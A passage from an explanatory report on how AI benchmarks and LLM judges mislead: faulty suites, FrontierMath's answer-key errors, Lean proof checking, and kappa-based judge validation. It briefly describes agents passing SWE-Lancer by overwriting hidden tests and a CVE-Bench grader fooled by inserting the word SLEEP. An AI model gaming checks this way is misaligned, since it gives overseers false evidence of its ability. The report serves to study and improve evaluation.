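Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten suites. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Where they could, they measured the effect on scores:

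| Suite | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every impossible request | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the suite came out | One agent's score 28 points too low |

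The kettle company's tests could easily have the same fault as τ-bench. If a customer demands a refund after 60 days, the assistant should leave the database unchanged, but an assistant that never answers does that too. On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, beating one built on GPT-4o. Every suite's makers could run such an agent in a few minutes before they publish a score.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, a suite that several of the same researchers had worked on. It tests whether agents can attack websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The grader looked for that word in the database's log without checking that the database had run the command, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request. This fault alone had inflated scores by 32.5%.

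A suite earns one point for each check it satisfies, so its total can hide a fatal flaw. A single failed check made SWE-Lancer's score meaningless. Zhu and colleagues also warn that their list may be incomplete and that their verdicts apply to the suites as they were at the time.

Zhu and colleagues criticized SWE-bench Verified for accepting wrong patches, citing a study in which agents passed 5.2% of its problems without a correct solution. But most of the faults OpenAI found in 2026 were unfair rejections, even though Verified had already followed the checklist's recommendations for preventing them. People had reviewed its tests, and the checklist cites that review as an example of good practice. Each problem also had a known solution that passed, but this check can miss unfair tests. On the Pylint item, the human fix passes because its author chose the function name that the tests require.

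The check most likely to have exposed the Pylint item is the one on surprising results, in which makers treat a task as suspect if it looks easy but agents keep failing it. OpenAI did a version of this check when it audited the problems o3 failed to solve. The check would have worked less well in August 2024, when GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the suite and one more failure was no surprise, so makers need to repeat it as models improve.

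## FrontierMath: errors in an expert answer key

Experts wrote the mathematics problems in FrontierMath specifically to test AI, an approach OpenAI now recommends for coding suites. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, when no model it tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. In June 2026 it released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

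### How the problems were written and graded

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). The problems had to be new and unpublished, so that they wouldn't be in models' training data. Each needed a definite answer, such as a large whole number or a matrix, that a program could check. Someone who hadn't done the mathematics was supposed to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

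A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short Python function. The grader runs the function and awards a point if the result is correct, regardless of the reasoning behind it. A mistake in the problem statement, the author's answer or the checking program can therefore fail a model that did the mathematics correctly.

By January 2026, Epoch AI had already found a few such mistakes, which it lists in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem in Tier 4, the hardest tier, had a faulty grader. When Epoch AI regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. Another Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement. A third error was in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered 281718171540 to the problem as written, but its author had meant to ask something else.

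An outsider found another mistake. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author replied that the formula was wrong. Apparently nobody had reported the mistake before, even though the problem was public.

### Two wrong answers in 35 problems

In 2024 Epoch AI had second reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that about 1 in 20 needed correction, and compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures. The sample was small. The online encyclopedia entry *FrontierMath* on systems-analysis.ru puts it at 35 problems, two with wrong answers. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7%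 and used 10% to be conservative.

Two errors in 35 problems is an error rate of about 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, so the true rate could easily have been double the estimate. If the true rate were around one-third, Epoch AI would have needed to check about 85 problems to measure it to within 10 percentage points, and each problem can take an expert hours or days to solve.

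But even the top of that interval is less than half of 42%, so an unlucky sample can't explain most of the difference. Part of it may come from what Epoch AI counted as an error. According to systems-analysis.ru, the second reviewers also found six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. If no problem had more than one fault, 10 of the 35 were faulty, or 29%. The interval around that figure is about 15% to 46%, which includes 42%.

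The reviewers may also have missed errors, because a reviewer who follows the author's solution line by line can easily accept the author's mistake. The sample was also out of date by the time Epoch AI finished the benchmark. The 2024 paper analysed a collection of 119 problems, and the final collection had 350, including 50 Tier 4 problems that mathematicians wrote later.

The low estimate affected how Epoch AI interpreted its results. In its October 2025 analysis, it found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once across all the runs it had. It guessed that more runs of the same models would raise this to at most 70%. It allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for current models. If it had allowed a third, none would have been left.

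Epoch AI also picked ten unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times, without success. These failures could mean that the problems are hard or that the answer key is wrong. Looking at which answers the models gave would have been more informative. When several models independently arrive at the same 12-digit number and the key has a different one, either they have all made the same mistake or the key is wrong.

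### The 2026 review

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. A month later it published the corrected version:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
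|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The 42% is not directly comparable with the figure from May, which covered only errors that the AI-assisted review classed as fatal. The changelog for the new version also doesn't give the number of errors in the statements, the answers or the checking programs, or describe how people confirmed them. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary by abvx that cites no sources, mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one answers, and correct ideas that authors had copied wrongly into the checking code. Small errors like these would be consistent with Epoch AI's repair of 135 of the 147 faulty problems.

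The same commentary says GPT-5.5 helped to find many of the errors. Using a model this way is sensible because few people can check such problems quickly, but the model probably finds some errors more easily than others. A reviewer has a reason to look when the model's answer differs from the key, but if the model makes the same mistake as the author, the answers match and the error stays in the benchmark. A fluent argument can also sway human reviewers, so they should work through a disputed step themselves before reading the model's version.

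*FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, cites Epoch AI as finding that scores were higher across the board after the corrections and rankings were similar. It reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and a Google system called AI co-mathematician from 48% to 75.6%.

The corrections probably don't explain all of GPT-5.5's gain. It originally solved 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. If it had kept all 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 29 of the remaining 41 private problems, or 71%. Its new score of 72.5% is slightly higher, so the two runs probably differed in other ways too. Digital Applied warns that the before-and-after figures come from different reports and have wide margins of error.

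### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and the key is wrong for 30 of them. A model that can solve 80% of problems solves 56 of the 70 sound ones and 24 of the 30 faulty ones. It gets no credit for those 24, so its score is 56%. In general, if a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong keys, then

observed score = a(1 − e)

| True accuracy | Score with 30% of keys wrong |
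|---|---|
| 60% | 42% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 70% |

The better model still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. A tester comparing two separate results would need about 2.5 times as many problems to detect the smaller gap. No model can score above 70% by solving the problems correctly, so models will seem to stop improving as they approach that level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. If a third of the old problems had fatal errors, no model could have scored 87% on the old version by solving them correctly.

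The formula assumes that a wrong answer never matches a wrong key. This is reasonable when the answer is a 12-digit number, but not when there are only two choices. If the kettle company's assistant only has to say whether a customer should get a refund, a wrong answer earns a point whenever the key is also wrong. With 30% of keys wrong, an assistant with a true accuracy of 60% scores 54% and one with 80% scores 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 8.

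### When the ranking changes

The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to what each model is good at. Suppose half of the 100 problems are in number theory and half in topology, and all 30 wrong keys are in topology. Two models have these results:

| | Number theory solved | Topology solved | True total | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70% | 46% |
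| Model B | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 48% |

Model A is better overall, but it loses 24 points for correct topology answers while Model B loses 12, so Model B scores higher.

Errors can be this uneven in practice. MMLU-Redux, a 2024 study, re-examined 5,700 questions from MMLU, the exam collection that HELM used. It estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a suite of expert-written questions released that year, had answers that conflicted with published research. A later review by the exam's makers put the error rate in a similar group of subjects at about 18%. Experts can disagree about whether a published finding refutes an answer, so the measured error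 rate depends partly on who does the checking.

A model can also gain an unfair lead if it has memorised wrong answers from the key. With 30% of keys wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would normally score 42%. If it had memorised half of the wrong answers, it would score 57%, ahead of a model with a true accuracy of 80% that had memorised none and would score 56%. This matters for FrontierMath because OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has access to all of their statements and all but 50 of the solutions. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI could test for memorisation by counting how often each model's old answers matched the wrong keys that Epoch later corrected, since a model that solves a problem properly is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer.

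### Checking proofs by machine

Another approach is to ask the model for a proof, which a program can check without an answer key. Epoch AI did this in September 2026 with a separate benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It has 68 problems from a collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026, so there were no known answers to record incorrectly. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics.

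Lean has a core program, the kernel, which checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules. To prevent cheating, a second program called Comparator runs the submitted proof through the kernel again, outside the model's workspace. Comparator also checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given, without changing a definition or adding an assumption. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs, but that they should very rarely let a false proof through.

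This kind of checking is good at catching small errors. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model and withdrew three of them a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the manuscripts borrowed. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

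A model can find a correct proof and still fail FrontierMath Erdős because it can't write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. In the first test of FrontierMath Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Those scores may understate the models' mathematical ability.

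Human referees can be more flexible. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 experts graded 39 AI submissions in ordinary language, with two or three referees for each. The referees could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. But their judgements were subjective, and experts have to repeat the work for every new system.

### What the formal statement means

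Even with Lean, someone has to translate each conjecture into code, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof proves the wrong statement. Such mistakes can be hard to see. For example, if the numbers in a Lean statement are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), then 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula that looks right may mean something different from what was intended.

Volunteers and researchers had already translated 50 of the 68 conjectures for Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, checked each one against the original. Epoch AI says its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain, so it is looking for more reviewers.

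Sometimes the original question is unclear. Erdős problem 741, which isn't one of the 68, asks about the density of certain sets of whole numbers. A set's density is the value that its share of the whole numbers up to N approaches as N grows. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the conjecture for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Lean can check both proofs, but mathematicians have to decide which version Erdős meant.

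## AI judges validated against human raters who disagree

A program such as Lean can check a proof, but none can check whether a reply to an angry customer was considerate. Developers often give such questions to a judge model. To test whether its verdicts are right, most compare them with people's.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the usual way to validate an AI judge. Several people label a sample of outputs. The evaluators merge those labels into one "gold label" per item, typically the most common answer, and accept the judge if it agrees with the gold labels often enough. The kettle company might have three support agents mark 200 of its assistant's replies as acceptable or not. If the judge matches the majority on 180 of them, the company lets it mark the next 20,000 alone. Guerdan and colleagues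 list about 20 earlier papers that compared single labels this way. They add that evaluators often collect only one human rating per item.

### Cohen's kappa

Agreement on 180 of 200 replies sounds good, but if nearly all the replies are acceptable, two raters who paid no attention could manage it. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

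Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each failed the same number of replies but chose them at random. Suppose two raters each fail 10% of the replies and agree on 90% of them. By chance, both would pass a given reply 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each rater fails half the replies, chance agreement drops to 50%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

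The gap between 0.44 and 0.80 reflects a real difference in how much the raters agreed on which replies to fail. In the case that scored 0.44, each rater failed 20 of the 200 replies, but only 10 of those were the same. In the case that scored 0.80, each failed 100, and 90 were the same.

| Share each rater fails | Chance agreement | Kappa at 90% agreement | Agreement needed for a kappa of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
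| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 85% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.69 | 90.4% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.44 | 94.6% |
| 5% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 97.2% |

In the bottom row, the raters agree on 90% of the replies and never fail the same one.

Many teams accept a judge if its kappa reaches a fixed threshold such as 0.7. As the table shows, this rule requires 85% agreement on one suite and 97% on another, so a judge can pass or fail because of how common bad replies are. The threshold also has no deep justification. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed calling a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but they described their divisions as arbitrary.

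Kappa also treats missed failures and false alarms alike. Suppose the support agents fail 40 of the 200 replies. One judge misses 16 of those and raises no false alarms, while another catches all 40 but wrongly fails 23 good replies. Their kappas are 0.71 and 0.70. The second judge is far better for a company worried about dangerous advice, but both pass a threshold of 0.7. The company should look at the two error rates separately and decide how high each can be.

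### Everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove that the labels are correct. Suppose the company has its three agents and its judge mark 100 replies to customers with damaged kettles, and they all fail the same 20 and pass the other 80. But 10 of the replies they passed include the claim that a kettle with a hairline crack is safe as long as it doesn't drip, which the agents learned from their training notes. An electrical engineer would fail all 10, because water can seep through a crack to the electrical parts. The true failure rate is therefore 30%, not the 20% that the agents and the judge agreed on.

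Hiring ten more agents from the same team wouldn't help, because they have read the same notes. The company needs either someone who knows something the raters don't or a record of what happened to the kettles.

The judge is unlikely to supply that independent view. It was trained on text that people wrote, including their misconceptions, and a company that tunes the judge's instructions until it reproduces the agents' labels will also reproduce the agents' mistake. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) acknowledge this limit in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, where they had a small judge model sort more than two million replies into six kinds, such as refusing or asking for clarification. The labels from three versions of the judge's instructions agreed at a kappa of 0.747, but Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that the three may share systematic errors. One person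 also checked 105 replies and agreed with the judge on 72 (68.6%, a kappa of 0.564), and they point out that even when the rater and the judge agree, that can't rule out errors they share.

The judge saw only each reply, not the request that prompted it. If a model said it was following its operator's instructions over a user's, the judge could not check whether it had. A person who read only the reply could not check either, and would probably agree with the judge.

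### Disagreement that a majority vote removes

The cracked-kettle case had a right answer that the raters didn't know, but sometimes well-informed people disagree for good reasons, and merging their labels hides this. One customer may find a joke friendly, for example, while another finds it flippant. A majority vote gives a reply that two of three agents approved the same label as one that all three approved. A judge that agrees with the minority on a hard case is therefore marked down as much as one that gets an easy case wrong.

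The merged label also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all potential raters would pass a reply and 40% would fail it, a random panel of three will fail it by majority vote about 35% of the time. Repeating the vote with three other people could therefore change whether the judge's answer counts as correct.

### Standards that change during the labelling

The procedure also assumes that raters know what they are looking for before they start. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied nine practitioners using a tool for building graders for language model outputs. They found that people work out the criteria they need for grading partly by grading, which they called criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance.

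An agent at the kettle company might begin by passing any reply that contains an apology. After 60 replies, she notices that some contain four apologies but no estimate of when the refund will arrive, and she starts failing those. Her first 60 labels therefore follow a different standard from the remaining 140. A judge that applies her new standard perfectly will disagree with some of her early labels, and the company will count these disagreements as the judge's errors.

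The agent's later standard is probably the better one, and a rule against changing it would lock in her first guess. The company can let raters revise their criteria on an initial batch, write them down, and then label a fresh batch. It can also mix 20 early replies back in at the end. If the agent now labels five of them differently, no judge could have matched her labels much more than three-quarters of the time.

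### Forcing a choice between two acceptable answers

A rater may also think two answers are both reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, and argue that it can affect ratings of properties such as helpfulness, relevance, factuality and toxicity. For example, when asked whether it is toxic to call a politician a clown, one rater might say yes, another might say no, and a third might think the instructions allow either answer. A forced-choice form makes the third rater pick one, while a "response set" form lets her tick every answer she finds reasonable.

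Forced choice loses information that nobody can recover afterwards. Suppose two groups of 100 people rate the comment:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | "Toxic" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Group B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60, if 30 of the 40 undecided pick "toxic" |

On a forced-choice form the groups look identical. But 70 people in group B would accept "not toxic", compared with 40 in group A.

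Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with a short equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that careful raters would give, E is the rates at which raters make mistakes, F is how people who accept several answers choose one, and O is the forced-choice result. They prove that even when raters make no mistakes, O determines θ only if the form has an option for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

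The way judges settle cases with more than one acceptable answer can reverse their ranking. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies have one right answer and the other 40 could reasonably pass or fail. On those 40, the human raters tend to pick "pass". Judge A identifies the same acceptable answers as the raters on all 100 replies, but picks "fail" when both are acceptable. Judge B gets 20 of the 60 clear cases wrong and picks "pass" on the open ones. When raters must choose one answer per reply, A agrees with them on 60 replies and B on 80. If any acceptable answer counts as correct, A scores 100 and B still scores 80.

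To find out which ranking to trust, Guerdan and colleagues examined how well the chosen judges would perform at content filtering and prevalence estimation. In filtering, a judge should block the same outputs that the population of raters would block. In prevalence estimation, it should find the same share of toxic outputs, for example, as the raters would. In simulations, ordinary agreement did not reliably predict performance on either task when people and judges resolved ambiguous cases in opposite directions. Random errors by raters mattered less because they affect the comparison with every judge in much the same way.

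Guerdan and colleagues then tried five commercial models as judges on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. Its forced-choice data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody knows what share of the people who gave those answers would also have accepted "toxic". They called this share β and tried several values. Claude Sonnet 3.5 always ranked first on ordinary agreement. The table compares how often that judge and the best of the five would have made the same allow-or-block decision as the raters.

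| β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 (Sonnet 3.5) |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 (Sonnet 3.5) |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 (Sonnet 3.5) |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 (Mistral Small) |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 (Mistral Small) |

At β = 0.3, the standard method picks a judge that does about 34% worse than the best one (0.55 against 0.84). At 0.2 or below, it picks the best one. The result therefore depends on β, which nobody measured. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because two of the five models gave 0.32 and 0.44 when asked for response sets. But the other three gave between 0.04 and 0.11, and models' answers are weak evidence of what the human raters meant anyway.

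The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers a broader set of 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Standard validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The 31% is a worst case, so standard validation can choose much worse judges, but the figure doesn't indicate how often this happens.

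In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters a form that covers every response set, or asking for response sets directly. If only forced-choice data exist, evaluators should compare the spread of human answers with the spread of the judge's answers over repeated runs, instead of comparing a single label from each. In the simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change, and one rating on a form with a "maybe" option did as well as three on a form without it.

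The kettle company could adopt the new form in an afternoon. But it should watch for agents who tick both boxes to avoid having to think, because a judge can't get an item wrong when every answer counts as acceptable.

### Judges that agree with people as well as people agree with each other

Many evaluators now compare a judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other, instead of using a fixed threshold. If two raters agree at a kappa of 0.54, evaluators can't expect a judge to agree with either of them at 0.9. Three 2026 papers make this comparison.

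*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage dependence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studies how models respond when a user disputes their answer, including whether they keep, modify, abandon or replace the original claim. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tests whether philosophical arguments can make a model abandon its position.

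| Check | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first sample (90 replies) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, second sample (180 replies) | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Alnasser and colleagues, fate of the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Au and Noronha, 30 shared items | 0.405–0.469 | 0.395 |

If a judge agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other, this suggests that replacing one rater with the judge would change the labels about as much as replacing that rater with another person. This is useful if the alternative is hiring another person. It doesn't show that the judge or the raters are right. If two raters agree with a kappa of 0.4, at least one of them must often be wrong, unless both answers are acceptable.

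Small samples make it easy to claim that an AI judge matches human raters. Au and Noronha's two annotators agreed on 21 of 30 items, and the 95% interval around their kappa runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.73. A judge could be much better or much worse than a person and still appear to match.

Au and Noronha conclude that the main source of error is ambiguity near the boundary between holding a position and partly giving way, rather than a systematic failure of the judge. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, which fits that explanation. But hurried annotators or vague instructions would also lower agreement between humans, and a flawed judge could then match that lower level.

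A better test uses only the cases on which the human annotators agree. When Alnasser and colleagues did this for the fate of the claim, the judge matched the two annotators' shared answer only 44.9% of the time, despite the near-identical kappas. Merging the four categories into two, kept and dropped, raised this to 85.2%. The judge could tell keeping a claim from dropping it but not, for instance, from softening it.

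The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with their other results. The two annotators agreed on 69 of 100 replies, so the judge matched them on 31 of those 69. Even if it had also matched the first annotator on all 31 replies where the two differed, it would have matched that annotator on only 62 of the 100. Over the full sample of 320 replies, it matched the same annotator 70.9% of the time. Either the 100 replies were unusually hard for the judge or one of the figures is wrong.

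An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on a single rule. In their second sample, Huang and colleagues checked 20 replies for each of nine rules. On the rule against flattery, human annotators agreed with each other at 0.76, but the main AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the humans at only 0.44. Two judges from other companies did worse, at 0.38 and 0.33. These figures rest on only 20 replies, so they are rough. Over the full set of replies, the three judges agreed with one another about flattery at 0.68 to 0.82. A team that validated one judge against another would have found good agreement and missed that all three applied the rule differently from the human annotators.

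A judge with only moderate agreement can still be good enough for some purposes. When Huang and colleagues had the same three judges score 26 chatbots, the rankings were nearly identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. All three judges ranked Grok-4.7 best and Grok-3 worst. But their violation rates differed. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 on every chatbot, by 2 to 13 percentage points. On the rule against tactics that prolong a conversation, it flagged 79.3% of replies, while Claude flagged 49.3%. The team had refined the written rules until Claude's verdicts fitted their own reading, so another judge could easily interpret the same words differently. A buyer could use any of the three judges to choose between two very different chatbots, but a regulator who wanted to cap violations at 20% would first have to specify which judge to use.

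### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas by eye doesn't settle how close they need to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a formal procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace human raters. The procedure requires at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 shared items.

The procedure leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the judge each agree with the remaining raters. Suppose rater A fails a reply, while raters B and C and the judge pass it. When A is left out, the judge matches both B and C, and A matches neither, so the judge wins that item. When B is left out, the judge and B both match C but not A, so they tie.

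Suppose that over 100 items the judge does better than rater A on 8, A does better on 12, and they tie on 80. The judge is slightly worse than A but much cheaper, so Calderon and colleagues let the evaluator set an allowance, ε, for how much worse it may be. With ε at 0.15, the evaluator tests whether the judge's deficit is smaller than 15 points. The observed deficit is 4 points with a standard error of about 4.5, which is good evidence that the true deficit is below 15. The evaluator repeats the comparison for raters B and C, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the judge if it passes against at least half of the raters.

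This is clearly better than "roughly similar", because the evaluator has to state the allowance and a small sample makes the test harder to pass. Calderon and colleagues propose an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, since experts cost more to replace. Those values are open to question, because people tend to hire experts for questions where mistakes do the most harm. A clinic might want a smaller allowance for its doctors than for its crowd workers.

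The test also measures correctness by agreement with the other raters. In the cracked-kettle case, the judge would tie with every agent on every item and pass easily. If an engineer joined the panel, she would be the only rater to disagree, and the judge would outscore her by agreeing with the majority.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

Once a company has a judge, it usually wants a number: what share of the assistant's replies are bad? If it knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can correct the judge's count. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge fails, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Then

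true failure rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge fails 20% of replies and has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the true failure rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 12.5%. In a set of 800 replies, that means 100 are bad. The judge catches 90 of those and wrongly fails 70 of the 700 good ones, which gives 160 fails, or 20%. Although the judge is right 90% of the time, it overstates the failure rate by more than half, because good replies are so much more common that it wrongly fails far more of them than it misses bad ones.

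Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests, and it has the same weaknesses here. The corrected failure rate is sensitive to the judge's error rates. It falls to 6.7% if the true specificity is 85% and rises to 17.6% if it is 95%. Measuring a specificity near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 replies that people have labelled good. If the assumed specificity is 90% and the judge fails fewer than 10% of the replies, the formula gives a negative rate, which suggests that the assumed specificity is too low or that chance skewed the sample.

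The judge's error rates may also change when the assistant does. A judge that caught 90% of the old version's mistakes may catch far fewer if a new version makes subtler ones, so the company should label a fresh sample after each major update. The formula also can't correct the raters' own errors, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are measured against their labels. In the cracked kettle example, both error rates would appear to be zero and the corrected figure would still be 20%.

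### When human judgement is all there is

There is a good objection to much of this. Unlike the safety of a kettle, whether a joke was funny or a reply was warm depends on what people think. On questions of policy, the company is entitled to decide what its assistant may say, and a rater who applies its rule correctly can't be wrong about it. If this is right, an AI judge should aim to agree with people on such questions.

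For taste, the objection is largely right, but it changes whose opinions matter. If the question is whether customers find a reply warm, three support agents are a small and unrepresentative sample, since they have read thousands of complaints and know what the company can afford. They could all agree and still misjudge how a first-time buyer would feel. A survey of customers would be the better standard, and it might find that 70% liked the reply and 30% didn't, which no single label can express.

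On policy questions, whoever sets the rule decides the right answer, and raters can misread the rule or apply an old version. The people in charge can also be inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that were already part of the official code. When raters disagree about a policy question, the company should ask the policy's owner to clarify the rule instead of taking a vote.

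Many questions that seem to be about taste are also partly factual. A customer may rate a reply as helpful because it was friendly and sounded sure, then discover that the refund link doesn't work. Users liked ChatGPT's April 2025 update, including some of its bad advice. The company could split "Was this reply helpful?" into three questions, asking the engineer whether the advice was correct, the policy's owner whether it followed policy, and a sample of customers whether they liked the tone.

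When raters disagree, someone still has to turn their ratings into a decision. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff for blocking a comment as a policy choice. A site might block a comment if half of its raters find it toxic, or if a tenth of them do. Majority voting sets the cutoff at half, often without anyone having chosen it.

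## Reviewing outputs until no new failures appear

A company can train a judge model to spot rude replies only after someone has noticed that its assistant is sometimes rude. The simplest way to find such problems is to read traces, the full records of sessions between users and the assistant. The reader notes what went wrong and sorts the notes into failure modes, which are distinct, recurring types of error. Reading is slow, so the reader needs a rule for when to stop.

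### The Husain–Shankar procedure

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend starting with 100 traces that cover a variety of users and tasks (*How many examples do I need for an eval?*, 2026). A person annotates at least the first 30 without help, because early suggestions from an AI agent could bias their judgement. The agent then searches the remaining traces for similar problems, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The person keeps reading past 100 as long as further traces reveal new failure modes or change existing ones.

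Changes to existing failure modes count as well as new failure modes, because of criteria drift. For example, the agent who began failing replies with no refund date had redefined a failure mode without finding a new one.

Each important failure mode then needs a grader. If a fixed rule can detect the failure, such as a refund larger than the price, a short program and a few passing and failing examples may be enough. If detecting it takes judgement, Husain and Shankar recommend a judge model and 100 to 200 examples labelled by a trusted expert. Between 10% and 20% of these can go into the judge's instructions, 40–45% can be used to refine the judge, and 40–45% should be kept unused for a final test. Ideally, each of the two larger sets contains 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails.

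The lower figures aren't quite consistent. If a set of 30 passes and 30 fails is 45% of the total, the company needs at least 134 labels. Rare failures also take much longer to collect. If a failure occurs in one chat in 100, the company would have to read about 6,000 random chats to find 60 examples of it. It would do better to search for likely cases.

Finally, the company builds a suite to rerun whenever it changes the assistant. Such suites often grow to 100 items or more, but the right size is whatever covers every important task and known failure while staying small enough to run often.

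### Where the idea of saturation comes from

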